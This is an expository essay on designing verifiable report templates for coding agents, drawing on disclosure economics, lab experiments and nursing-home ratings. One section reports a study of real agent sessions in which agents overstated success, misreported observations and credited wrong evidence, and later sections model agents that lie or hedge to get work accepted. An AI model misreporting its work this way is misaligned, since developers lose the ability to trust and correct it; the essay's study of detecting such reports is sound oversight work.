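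The condition always holds if a further true answer adds no more to a strong report than to a weak one. For example, if only the best answer counts, the reviewer can check just the highest claim. The condition always fails if true answers strictly reinforce each other. The result also assumes that checks are exact, that the reviewer can commit to a checking rule, and that she can treat anyone she catches giving a false answer as having no true answers. The last assumption is mostly for convenience, because one check is still enough in the favourable case even if she has to believe the value she has just seen.

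Template designers can look for fields that are useless without each other and use one record to check them together. In the example above, that record is the signed statement that ties a test result to a version of the code.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole report

A developer who must accept or reject the work usually faces the unfavourable case. Suppose she requires at least eight of the ten conditions to be checked. An agent that has checked six gains nothing by admitting it. If it claims eight and she looks up one of them at random, it has a 75% chance of escaping detection. If acceptance is worth 1 to the agent, deterring the false claim takes a penalty of 3 on top of rejection. With three lookups, the agent's chance falls to 36% and a penalty of about 0.56 is enough. Deterring an agent that has checked seven takes a penalty of 7 with one lookup or about 1.7 with three.

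If no such penalty exists, the developer can't learn everything, but she can still choose the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, solve this problem for a listener who can check one of two aspects of a speaker's claim. The speaker always wants acceptance and risks nothing worse than rejection.

Their main tool is a limit on what any rule can achieve. Suppose one agent has a genuine pass on the right version, so the developer should accept its work. A second agent has the pass but the wrong version, and a third has the right version but no pass. When the developer hears the claim that gives the first agent its best chance, she either rejects the work, which is a mistake about the first agent, or accepts it after seeing at most one field. If she accepts, at least one of the other two agents could have made the same claim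 and been accepted. The probabilities of a mistake about the three agents must therefore add up to at least 1. If there are finitely many possible reports, a standard linear programme can find the best rule by minimising the average probability of a mistake, subject to one such constraint for every trio of this kind.

A developer can better choose which field to check if she listens to the agent's claim. Suppose the date code and the currency code each have a coverage figure between 0 and 100, with every combination equally likely, and she should accept if the two add up to at least 100. If she ignores what the agent says, her best rule is to measure one figure and accept if it is at least 50, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If she asks the agent to name a figure of at least 67 and measures that one, she is wrong only a sixth of the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does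 better in this example, and choosing at random which figure to measure brings the error back to a quarter.

Sometimes she does need to randomise. Suppose three yes-or-no conditions matter, all eight combinations are equally likely, and she should accept if at least two are true. She can ask the agent to name two, check one of them at random, and accept if it is true. Her only mistake is to accept agents with exactly one true condition half the time, so her overall error rate is 3/16. Without randomising, the lowest error rate she can achieve is 1/4.

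Glazer and Rubinstein show that a fixed rule is enough for two figures if all combinations are equally likely, a higher figure never makes acceptance less appropriate, and the set of reports that deserve rejection is closed and convex (it includes its boundary and has no dents). The best rule is then to ask for one figure above a fixed threshold. For two fields with finitely many possible answers, the reviewer never needs any randomization more complex than a fair coin toss. She also doesn't need to commit to the best rule in advance, because following it is still in her interest once she has heard the claim. The best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. If a share d of reports deserve acceptance, rejecting everything is wrong with probability d, checking one claim at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − d)/2, and the smaller of these can't exceed one third.

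A single check is still a rather poor way to separate good reports from slightly worse ones. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, study a buyer who can inspect one of a product's several yes-or-no features. They show that if the buyer accepts a product with j good features with probability q, the buyer must accept one with j − 1 with probability at least (j − 1)/j times q. The seller of the worse product can make the same claims as the seller of the better one, and the buyer catches the false claim only by inspecting the one feature that differs. So a developer who makes one lookup and always accepts agents with ten true answers must accept those with nine at least 90% of the time, unless she adds a penalty.

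Ball and Gao also find that letting the seller suggest which features to check can work. In the equilibria they construct, the seller names its k best features without saying how good they are, and the buyer inspects one of them at random and buys only if it is good. If it is bad, the buyer learns that fewer than k features are good. The buyer follows the suggestion only if the price is within a certain range, which is higher when the seller names more features.

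### Unreliable checks and predictable ones

In the ten-condition example, lying and honesty have the same expected score, so a small flaw in the check can favor lying. Suppose the log wrongly appears to confirm a false claim one time in five, perhaps because a test has a misleading name. The agent with six true claims and four false ones then passes the check 68% of the time and expects 6.8 points, compared with 6 for honesty. If m is the chance of wrongly confirming a false claim, the further penalty for being caught must be m/(1 − m) times the number of claims, or 2.5 points here, to remove this advantage.

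Logs can also miss tests that did run. If this happens 5% of the time, an honest agent with ten true claims has its whole report rejected one time in twenty. Because a single lookup can sink the whole report, the developer should check again before rejecting it, for example by asking the agent to point to the entry. Carroll and Egorov note that rules that punish any mismatch between claim and check fail when checks are noisy. Rules based on reported ratios are less sensitive to noise, and in one of their examples the receiver still learns the answers almost perfectly when the noise is small.

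Announcing which field will be checked does more damage. If the agent knows that the developer will check month ends, it can run only that test, claim to have tested all ten conditions, and collect 10 points for one point's worth of work. A reviewer who always checks the first line creates the same problem, because report writers will soon concentrate on that line. It is safest to have a program that the agent can't read pick the field after the agent has submitted its answers. The researchers in Gujarat also kept their targets secret.

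The rule can be public. Even if agents know they must show one figure of at least 67, an agent with two weak figures can't meet that requirement. But the rule also encourages agents to put all their effort into one field. Glazer and Rubinstein's model leaves out this effect because it takes the quality of the work as given.

### What people do when they can check one claim

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, turned Glazer and Rubinstein's model into a laboratory game with 540 students in Nottingham. The sender saw two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in one version of the game, or at least 9 in the other. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, and the sender earned a point whenever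 the receiver accepted.

Some groups played without evidence. In others, the receiver picked one card to see after hearing the claim. In still others, the sender picked which card to show, as in a companion model that Glazer and Rubinstein published in 2006. Each group played 30 rounds and saw the true cards after every round.

| | No card shown | Receiver picks the card | Sender picks the card |
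|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, good hand is 11 or more | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Best possible in equilibrium | 56% | 81% | 81% |
| Right decisions, good hand is 9 or more | 64% | 87% | 83% |
| Best possible in equilibrium | 66% | 89% | 89% |

Seeing one card helped receivers a great deal, but it didn't make senders much more honest. In the version with a threshold of 11, senders with bad hands reported them truthfully 12% of the time without evidence, 19% when the receiver picked the card and 20% when the sender did. These differences could easily be due to chance. This fits the theory, since the decision was all-or-nothing and a liar risked only rejection. Evidence did change how senders lied. Without it, they reported 22% of bad hands as exactly 11. That rose to 42% when the receiver picked the card and 35% when the sender did, as senders tried to keep one of the two numbers true.

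When senders chose which card to show, those who claimed a good hand showed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers given the choice checked the higher claim in only 65% of cases, and none did so every time. They seemed to be trying to catch liars, and they found a false number in 30% of the claims of a good hand. They rejected 95% of those claims, and were right to, because only about a tenth of the hands were good. When the number matched, they usually accepted, even if the card was low.

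Given how senders behaved, receivers would have been right 85% of the time if they had always checked the higher claim and accepted only when it was true, at least 7, and part of a claimed good hand. Checking one claim at random, and accepting a claimed good hand whenever that claim was true, would have been right 79% of the time, about what receivers achieved. The first rule does better because a sender with two weak cards has to either lie about the higher one or reveal that it is weak. A reviewer who finds that one line matches the log should therefore also ask whether poor work could easily have produced the same line.

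The overall results differed only slightly depending on who picked the card, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is encouraging for forms that let reporters choose which evidence to attach, although Burdea and her colleagues warn that giving up control might hurt receivers in more complex settings. The attached item also may not be the reporter's strongest. *Selected Facts*, a theoretical study of senders who choose one fact to reveal, finds that senders don't always show their strongest fact in the equilibrium that is best for them.

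### How checked fields affect unchecked ones

The formula for unequal fields has an awkward consequence for fields that nobody can check. If p must be at least v/(V + F) and p is zero, then v must be zero too. Any credit for such a field is an invitation to lie, however carefully the developer checks the others. (An unverifiable answer can still help her interpret evidence, which is different from earning credit by itself.)

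But many statements that nobody can check today become checkable later. Ray Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012) argue in *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements* that audited accounts discipline managers' profit forecasts, because the audited figure eventually confirms or contradicts a forecast that nobody could verify at the time. They used audit fees to measure how thoroughly a company had its accounts verified. Companies that committed to higher fees issued forecasts more often, and those forecasts were more specific, more accurate and more informative to investors. This is a correlation, and companies that pay for thorough audits may be more open in other ways too. Still, it suggests pairing a field for an estimate with a later field for the actual figure. An agent estimating how many invoices the date fault affected will be more careful if the billing records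 show the true number a month later and somebody compares the two.

Checking some fields can also shift misreporting to the others. In *A Theory of Hard and Soft Information*, Bertomeu and Marinovic (2016) model a firm that can issue verified figures, unverified statements or both. In their model, misreporting is more likely when unverified statements accompany verified figures, and requiring firms to disclose the verified figures can reduce what they convey through the unverified statements. They also show that adding the two kinds together produces a total that is soft, or unverifiable. For example, if an agent has a proven coverage of 50 and rates its own work at 100, a form that shows only the average of 75 hides the only number the developer could have relied on.

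Making checks easier doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the model in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender addressing the public gives coarser information when verification becomes easier.

The two accounts of spillovers apply to different fields. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar studied forecasts of quantities that audited accounts would later report, whereas there may never be a record to compare a self-rating with. A designer should therefore first ask whether any checked field will eventually report the same quantity as an unchecked one. If none will, it is safer to print the unchecked answer separately and give it no credit.

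### Star ratings for nursing homes

The United States has rated its nursing homes using both checked and unchecked fields since 2008. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people, gives each home one to five stars. The rating starts with the findings of state inspectors, who arrive unannounced about once a year. It then rises or falls with staffing levels and measures of residents' health, both of which came largely from the homes' own reports in the system's first years. A home with three stars from the inspectors could reach five because of the figures it reported itself.

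One of these health measures is the share of residents who have had a fall causing major injury. *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls for Quality Measurement on Nursing Home Compare* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) compared the homes' reports with hospital bills sent to Medicare. The bills showed 150,828 such falls among residents between 2011 and 2015, and the homes had reported only 57.5% of them. Some of the omissions may be careless rather than dishonest, but either way, a home that reports every fall looks more dangerous than an equally safe home that leaves out half of them.

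The hospital that writes the bill has no stake in the home's rating, and CMS already receives the bill. CMS could therefore check this field for every home without a visit. The bills cover only falls that led to a hospital stay paid for by Medicare, so the field is only partly verifiable.

Most nursing homes had lower staffing figures once auditable records replaced their own summaries. Homes used to fill in a form at the time of the inspection, giving their staffing for the previous two weeks. Since July 2016 they have had to submit the hours worked each day from payroll and other auditable records, and CMS began using these figures in its ratings in April 2018. Jordan Rau (2018) reported in the *New York Times* article *'It's Almost Like a Ghost Town'* that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, with an average drop of 12%.

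False answers don't account for all of that drop. A home could have taken on extra staff when it expected the inspectors, then truthfully reported that fortnight's unusually high staffing. Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019), in *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, found in the payroll data that staffing rose around the time of inspections and fell afterwards. The visits were unannounced, but a home that hadn't seen an inspector for eleven months could guess that one was due. When daily records cover the whole year, a home has no single reporting period to prepare for.

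Payroll records are still not fully independent, because the homes compile and submit them. But they are harder to falsify than a summary, since the hours have to match what the home pays its staff, and CMS can audit them. CMS also penalized missing data. In July 2018 it cut the staffing rating of almost 1,400 homes to one star because they had too many days without a registered nurse or had not supplied payroll records that would show otherwise.

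## Wording the fields against vague and overbroad answers

A nursing home that submits its payroll for every day of the year can no longer pick a good two weeks to describe. Most fields give the reporter more discretion, because even a reporter that has to answer truthfully can choose how to word its answer.

Suppose the billing program has 260 tests. The agent ran 214 of them and all passed, but the other 46 need a database that it couldn't reach. None of the 214 uses a date at the end of a month. The agent could then write any of these:

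| Answer | What the agent chose | What the developer doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| "I tested the date handling" | A scope wide enough to seem to include month ends | No test used a month-end date |
| "Month-end invoices should now be right" | A hedge | The agent is guessing |
| "100% of the tests passed" | The denominator, 214 instead of 260 | 46 tests never ran |
| "I tested the change carefully before delivery" | Boilerplate | Which tests the agent ran |

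These answers all fill the field, so a format designed to expose missing answers doesn't help. *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) gives some everyday examples. A college ranked tenth is likely to call itself a "top 10" college. Researchers often write that a result is significant at the 5 percent level when it barely is, but give the exact figure when the result is much stronger. Such phrases rule out a worse rank or result but leave open a much better one.

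### Why a sceptical reader may accept "at least 20%"

Grossman's buyer, described earlier, reads "at least six apples" as exactly six, because a seller with seven could charge more by saying so. But if the reviewer only accepts or rejects, the reporter may gain nothing by giving a better figure.

Suppose coverage can be anything from 0 to 100%, with every figure equally likely, and the developer accepts an agent's change if she expects coverage of at least 60%. An agent can prove any true statement about its coverage, however vague, but can't prove a false one. Suppose also that every agent with coverage of 20% or more proves "at least 20%" and nothing more precise. Their average coverage is 60%, so she accepts all their changes. An agent at 15% can't prove that statement, and an agent at 95% has no reason to prove its exact figure because she already accepts its work.

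To see what this costs the developer, suppose each point of coverage above 60 in accepted work is worth 1 to her and each point below 60 costs her 1:

| | Agents prove the exact figure | Agents prove "at least 20%" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes she accepts | 40% | 80% |
| Accepted changes with coverage below 60 | None | Half |
| Average coverage of accepted changes | 80 | 60 |
| Her average gain per report | 8 | 0 |

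She would also gain 0 by rejecting every change without reading it, so the field is worth nothing to her even though every answer in it is true and comes with proof.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, identify which patterns of this kind can last when the reviewer has a limited number of possible decisions. First, no reporter may get a worse decision than it would by proving the exact truth. Second, each decision must be the reviewer's best one, on average, for the reporters who receive it. Any pattern that meets both conditions and leads to one definite decision for each true figure is an equilibrium. "At least 20%" meets both conditions. Reporters below 20% or above 60% would do no better by proving their exact figures, and those in between would do worse.

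"At least 40%" and exact figures would also meet the conditions. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, show that the same situation can support both full disclosure and the pattern that suits reporters best, as well as every payoff between the two. So the theory doesn't predict that reporters will give vague answers, and a designer can try to steer them away from doing so.

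The developer could print a rule beside the field: "We read a range as its lowest figure." She would then reject an agent that proves only "at least 20%", so agents with coverage of 60% or more would prove "at least 60%" instead. She can easily keep to this rule in the example. If the agents ignored it and kept writing "at least 20%", she would lose nothing by rejecting them all, because their work is worth nothing to her on average.

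She could also make her response more gradual by doing less manual testing on changes with higher coverage. If agents then get their work released sooner, an agent with coverage of 95 gains by distinguishing itself from one at 60, and unraveling can start again.

Shishkin and colleagues draw the same contrast for a buyer and a seller. If the buyer can purchase any fraction of a product, every equilibrium fully reveals its quality, but if she has to buy whole units, the seller may be able to withhold information.

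Adding a third decision isn't always enough. In one of their examples, a buyer can take nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. The seller earns half as much from the product alone as from the bundle. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, the seller does best by sending the same message for qualities between 25 and 31 as for those above 69. A form can at least rule out that message by accepting only a single figure or an unbroken range.

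### Vague answers in the laboratory

Deversi and colleagues tested the effect of banning ranges as answers. In their experiment, 158 people in Munich played 15 rounds, and each person stayed a sender or a receiver throughout. The sender saw a secret number from 0 to 5 and wanted the receiver to guess high, while the receiver wanted to guess correctly. In half of the groups, the sender could give any range that contained the true number, so a sender with a 2 could send "2 to 5". In the other half, the sender had to give the exact number or send nothing. Senders could not lie, and both players learned the true number after each round.

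| | Ranges allowed | Exact number or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who disclosed something | 75% | 51.5% |
| Average number among those who disclosed | 3.08 | 3.59 |
| Where the true number lay in the range left open | 13% of the way up | 25% of the way up |
| Where receivers guessed | 25% of the way up | 33% of the way up |

Senders who could use ranges used them skilfully. For true numbers from 2 to 5, their most common message was a range from the true number to the top of the scale. About 57% of receivers hardly ever guessed the middle of the range, while the others often did, as if every number in "2 to 5" were equally likely.

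A drawback of banning ranges is that some senders who would have given a range now send nothing. If senders with a 0 or a 1 stay silent in the model behind the experiment, the ban lowers the average error from 1.25 to 0.67 for a reader who always guesses the midpoint, but raises it from 0 to 0.17 for a reader who reasons perfectly.

The results partly support this. Exact messages reduced the errors of the midpoint guessers by about 0.25. The other receivers' errors rose by 0.14, and errors across all receivers fell by 0.06, but both changes could have been chance. The overall improvement became statistically significant when the researchers kept only the 70% of rounds in which senders followed their best strategy, but they chose that test after seeing the data. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that exact answers protect careless readers, but only weak evidence that they help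 readers on average.

A required field removes much of the drawback of asking for exact answers, because a reporter can't avoid the question by staying silent if the form has a strict rule for blanks. Deversi and colleagues conclude that when disclosure is mandatory, it is also crucial to require precise language. They describe a useful compromise from Stiftung Warentest, Germany's main consumer-testing organisation, which gives products both an exact mark and a summary such as "very good". Companies can't advertise the summary without the mark.

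The experiment leaves out the risk that people may give an exact but false answer to an exact question. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, studied a game in which lying was possible. Two players could contribute to a joint project, and only the leader knew whether its value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, both did well if both contributed, but each did better by letting the other contribute alone. A leader who admitted that the value was intermediate therefore risked losing the follower's contribution.

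When leaders had to name a single value, they often claimed that an intermediate value was high. When they could be vague, they lied much less and instead wrote "intermediate or high" or left the message blank. But leaders with a high value usually said so plainly, so a vague message was a strong hint that the value was only intermediate. Followers didn't seem to notice and went on contributing as before.

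This suggests that a template should ask for exact answers mainly where a record could contradict them. An exact lie about the number of tests run is easier to deal with than a vague truth, because the developer can catch it. Where no record exists, demanding precision may only replace "fairly confident" with an invented "95%". The lies in this game helped both players earn more, so people may be less willing to tell lies that harm the reader.

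### Answers too long to digest

A reporter can also give an exact, complete answer in a form that few people will work through. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) studies this with a game in which senders had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully, but could present it as a single number or as up to 20 numbers that summed to it. As before, senders wanted high guesses and receivers wanted accurate ones.

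Senders used sums of five or fewer numbers less than half the time. If receivers had treated a long sum as a sign of a low number, every sender with a secret number above 1 would have reported it simply. With experience, senders tended to use short sums for secret numbers of 8 or more, sums of at least 15 numbers for secret numbers of 3 or less, and long sums for about a third of the numbers in between. This helped senders, because receivers guessed too high for both low and middle numbers.

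Feedback after each round had largely eliminated blanks in the experiment described earlier, but it didn't stop this practice, perhaps because a long answer seems to contain everything the reader needs. About 13% of participants underestimated how often long sums hid low numbers, and 34% overestimated their own score on an arithmetic test. In the researchers' statistical model, these two errors together could explain why receivers guessed too high for middling numbers, but the first alone could not.

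The average annual report that US companies file with their regulator grew from about 30,000 words in 2000 to 42,000 in 2013, and General Electric's for 2014 ran to 257 pages. Such reports may be long for good reasons, so length alone proves little. A coding agent, however, can produce that much text in minutes. A field should therefore ask for a short answer, with the full log attached, so that the reader doesn't have to search the log for it.

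### Climate reports under a recommended framework

Companies can support a reporting framework and still disclose little of use. In 2017 an international task force on climate-related financial disclosures recommended that companies report on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The recommendations were voluntary. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and Webersinke (2022) used a language model to analyse disclosures by companies that had declared support for them. They concluded that this support was mostly cheap talk, and that companies mainly chose to report information that matters little for judging their climate risks.

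In a 2024 paper, the same researchers measured the share of climate commitments in companies' annual reports that were imprecise. Voluntary disclosure was associated with a larger share, and investor engagement targeted at climate issues with a smaller one. Companies with a larger share also tended to have faster growth in emissions. These are correlations, and a language model classified the commitments, so the results don't show that the framework made companies vaguer. They do suggest that a heading such as "strategy" does little by itself to prevent vague answers. A company can write "we are committed to reducing our emissions" under it, and no later emissions figure would clearly contradict that.

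### Coding agents that reported "All clean" and "Done"

The laboratory senders were vague in order to raise the receiver's guess. Coding agents often have the opposite fault, and make a definite claim that covers more than their work established. Yang and colleagues studied this in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They looked for cases in which a developer challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They could classify 339 such claims, some of which fell under more than one heading:

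| Type of error | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | Reporting a finished task when part of it was missing |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Reporting 14 items on a list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Presenting one possible cause as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Crediting a new version with a check on an old one |

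Many of these claims came with real edits and passing checks. In one case, an agent ran a program that checks code for errors and formatting faults, but filtered the output to lines containing "Checked". The agent saw only "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." The "Checked" line shows that the program ran, but it can appear even when the program has found problems. A later check found a formatting error.

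In another case, a developer wanted changes added to a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the main project, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy, so the pull request didn't include the changes.

A third agent tested a plugin in isolation, using a stand-in for the program that normally loads it. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The agent had taken success under one set of conditions as proof of success under another.

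Correcting such errors took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and under six minutes, because a few very long cases raised the averages.

These cases can't show how common the errors are, because they include only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Yang and colleagues therefore examined 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or didn't support. Among those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

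That figure describes the sample and may not hold for coding agents in general. The sessions come from public projects whose developers agreed to share their logs, and these early adopters may use agents differently from developers at a bank or a hospital. Abandoned sessions may have left no logs. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, but they couldn't settle every claim, so the true share in the sample could be higher.

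They also built a detector, FaithDetector, by giving the language model GPT-6 Astra a list of the error types to look for. They compared it with the same model given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. Both saw the report and the log of the work before it:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged | 87% | 60% |
| Flags that were correct | 91% | 79% |
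| Macro-F1, a combined accuracy score | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The test covered 2,356 claims, about one in five of them unfaithful, judging by the figures. About 97% of the claims FaithDetector left unflagged were faithful, which makes it useful for deciding what to check first, but it missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. The scores depend on the researchers' own labels, which may share some of the detector's mistakes. Because the two methods differed in several ways, the test doesn't show how much the list of error types contributed.

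### Four details that make an answer harder to stretch

The errors in these cases suggest four details to ask for in any field about completed work:

- **The object and its version.** "Done" should name the pull request and the version of the code that it now contains.
- **The conditions.** A test with a stand-in program should be described as one.
- **The denominator.** A count of passes needs the number of tests that ran and the number that exist.
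- **What remains untested.** This belongs beside the claim, because a reader may never reach a separate section on limitations.

Yang and colleagues make a similar proposal and add that writers should name the record that supports a claim. They point out that nobody has yet tested whether reports written this way lead to better decisions.

It works better to build these details into the question than to ask reporters to "be specific". Here are three vague answers, rewritten from the same facts. The first two come from the billing program, and the company in the third is invented:

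| Vague answer | Better question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "100% of the tests passed" | How many tests exist, how many ran and how many passed, and on which version? | 260 exist; 214 ran on the delivered version and passed; 46 did not run because the database was unavailable |
| "Month-end invoices should now be right" | Which month-end dates did you test, and what was the result? | None. I changed the date calculation but ran no test with a month-end date |
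| "We are committed to reducing our emissions" | What were your emissions in the base year and last year, what is your target, and which sources do the figures exclude? | 50,000 tonnes in 2019 and 46,000 in 2025; target of 30,000 by 2030; suppliers' emissions excluded |

The second answer looks much worse than the original, although the work is the same. If the developer penalises answers like the second more than vague ones, the agents will give vague answers.

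She should also avoid rewarding caution for its own sake, because an agent can avoid every false claim by claiming almost nothing. One agent in the study reported adding an explanatory label in seven places, but one of those places had received only the supporting code. A good correction would keep the claim for the other six and flag the seventh, whereas withdrawing the whole claim would hide real work. Yang and colleagues suggest testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one hedged too heavily. All three should get the same credit for the work and different scores for the reporting.

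### When to offer a fixed list of answers

If the designer knows the possible cases, she can list them and have the agent choose one instead of writing its own answer. For "Done", the list might be "written", "tested", "in the requested pull request", "merged" and "running for customers". An agent that had uploaded its code to the wrong place would have to choose "tested" or make a claim the developer could disprove by opening the pull request.

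Lists of ranges can recreate the "at least 20%" problem. Suppose the form offers coverage of 0–25, 25–50, 50–75 and 75–100, and the developer still requires expected coverage of at least 60. Agents in the 50–75 range average 62.5, so she accepts them all, although two in five are below 60. Putting a boundary at 60 fixes this, but it gives reporters a strong reason to land just above it, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did just below the legal limit. If a record of the exact figure exists, it is better to ask for that figure.

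Fixed lists also lose information. An agent that runs into a problem nobody foresaw, such as a test that passes only on every second attempt, has to choose the closest option. An "other" option with a line of text lets the agent describe the problem. Until somebody has read that description, the developer should treat the answer no better than the worst option on the list, or agents will use "other" to give vague answers. If the same explanation keeps appearing, she can add it to the list.

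Sometimes a vague answer is accurate. Deversi and colleagues note that a reporter may use a range to convey real uncertainty, and that forcing an exact figure would make readers too confident. An agent that estimates coverage from a sample of files should be able to report "55 to 65, estimated from 40 files". Unlike "at least 20%", this answer gives the sample size, which shows why the range is wide.

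A form can also require more evidence than a claim needs. FaithDetector flagged an agent's claim that installing some software packages had created a certain file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the file had been absent before and a successful installation normally creates it. A field worded to rule out every such inference would make agents spend time confirming claims that are already well supported.

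### Whether easier checking makes reporters vaguer

Checks catch specific false answers much more easily than vague true ones, so more checking can push reporters towards vagueness. In the earlier example, the agent didn't check month-end dates. It scores 1 for a false "checked" if the developer accepts it, loses 4 if she catches it, and scores 0 for "not checked". If the field also accepts free text, she might give partial credit of 0.6 for "I reviewed the month-end handling", which the agent can truthfully write after a glance at the code.

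If she audits a fraction q of answers, a lie brings the agent 1 − 5q on average. At an audit rate of 5%, the lie brings 0.75, so the agent lies. At 10%, it brings only 0.5, so the agent gives the vague answer instead. The higher rate stops the lie, but no audit rate will get her an honest "not checked", because the vague answer always brings the agent more.

Theorists disagree about whether easier checking makes a sender vaguer. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, it does, because bold claims prompt more of a large audience to check. The argument needs more work before anyone relies on it, because one worked example treats 3/8 as the maximum of an expression that reaches 1 a few lines later. The same paper cites a single-reader model by Matysková and Montes, in which the sender may reveal more to discourage the reader from investigating. A developer reading a handover report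 is closer to the single-reader case.

In the numerical example, the problem comes from the 0.6 credit for the vague answer. If the developer instead gives "I reviewed the month-end handling" the same credit as "not checked", the agent gains nothing by being vague, and auditing one in five "checked" answers is again enough to deter it from lying.

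## Handling fields that nobody can check

The developer can refuse to reward "I reviewed the month-end handling" because she knows which honest answer it replaces. No record can contradict the confidence line in her template, so she has nothing to compare it with. She can drop the line, keep it as background to the fields she can check, or change what the agent gains from its answer. The choice depends mostly on how far the agent's interests differ from hers.

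### How much an unchecked answer can convey

Sobel and Crawford worked out what a reporter can convey through talk when his interests only partly match the reviewer's. He will tell her only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges can be finer when their interests are closer.

The usual worked example is Kartik's model from earlier with the penalty for lying set to 0. Here t is the probability the agent assigns to the work being right, and the developer's estimate of t determines how much she tests by hand. The agent wants that estimate to be t + b, where b is the agent's bias.

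Take b = 0.05, so that the agent wants five points more credit than it deserves. It can't convey an exact figure, because if she believed such figures, an agent at 60% would write 65%. But three answers can work:

| Answer | Agent's chance that the work is right | Developer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–13% | 7% |
| Medium | 13–47% | 30% |
| High | 47–100% | 73% |

An agent at 40% would like her to believe 45%. "Medium" leaves her estimate 15 points below 45% and "high" would put it 28 points above, so the agent truthfully answers "medium". The ranges are wide enough that even the smallest lie would leave her estimate further from the agent's target than the truth does.

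An agent on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between them, which works out only if each range is 4b wider than the one below it. With N ranges, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. They have to fit on a scale of length 1 and leave some room for the lowest range, so the number of answers with different meanings is at most the largest N for which

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

| Bias (b) | Most answers that can differ in meaning | What the top answer covers | Developer's typical error (root mean square) |
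|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–100% | 29 points |
| 0.10 | 2 | 30–100% | 18 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 47–100% | 13 points |
| 0.01 | 7 | 74–100% | 6 points |

Ten levels of confidence are therefore too many even for an agent with a bias of 0.01. These numbers are upper limits. Whatever the bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the agent writes anything it likes and the developer ignores the answer.

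A small b describes a reporter that does best with a little more credit than it deserves and would be worse off with far too much. An agent that does whatever gets its work accepted does best with an estimate of 100%, whether its true chance is 10% or 90%. The gap between that estimate and the truth is 90 points in one case and 10 in the other, so no single value of b fits, and the 10-point gap doesn't indicate a small bias. This agent always answers "high", like the reporters who all typed 100 for coverage, and the developer learns as little as she would with a bias of 0.25 or more.

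Readers can believe even that agent on questions where no answer makes acceptance more likely. If it could have stored dates in either of two equally good formats, it has no reason to lie about which one it chose. A free-text line for such details helps whoever works on the code next.

### Letting a remark explain the record

Suppose the testing service's log shows one failure among the 214 tests, and the agent knows the test failed because the clock on the testing machine was wrong. The log is accurate, but it misleads the developer about the code.

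Lizzeri, Lou and Perego (2026), in *The Limits of Verifiability*, study reporters who know more than their evidence can prove and who share some of the reviewer's preferences. Tying a reporter's claims to the evidence makes them more credible but prevents the reporter from correcting misleading evidence. They find that verifiability improves communication when the reporter's and reviewer's preferences are far enough apart and hinders it when they are close enough. In the second case, full disclosure of the evidence is inefficient, and reporters would not sustain it in equilibrium. If a reporter can submit both evidence and unverifiable remarks, the remarks can put misleading evidence in context.

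This result is theoretical, so the designer still has to judge which case applies. An agent that wants the billing program to work will blame the clock only when the clock was at fault, while one that wants its work accepted will find a similar excuse for every failure.

The developer can make some use of the remark without determining the agent's motives. She can treat it as a suggestion about where to look, correct the clock, and rerun the test. She can then use the new result in deciding whether to accept the work.

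Remarks that count against the work need less caution. If the agent writes "all the tests use the same sample invoice, so they may miss faults in others", it gains nothing by making this up. A simple rule is that unchecked remarks can lower her estimate but never raise it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) builds a comparable discount into a system of AI agents with a limited audit budget. Without an audit, the receiver approves a proposal only if it is within a safety margin and backed by recognised types of claim. With this kind of discount, even partial audits can constrain what the agents send.

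The rule protects the developer from flattery, but an agent seeking acceptance will never volunteer a remark that can only hurt it, so the developer won't get the warning about the sample invoice.

### Records and promises in the laboratory

A reporter might also commit in advance to how it will answer. For example, the agent could promise before starting that it will write "high" only if every changed line of code ran during a test. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) compares promises of this kind with a ban on false messages.

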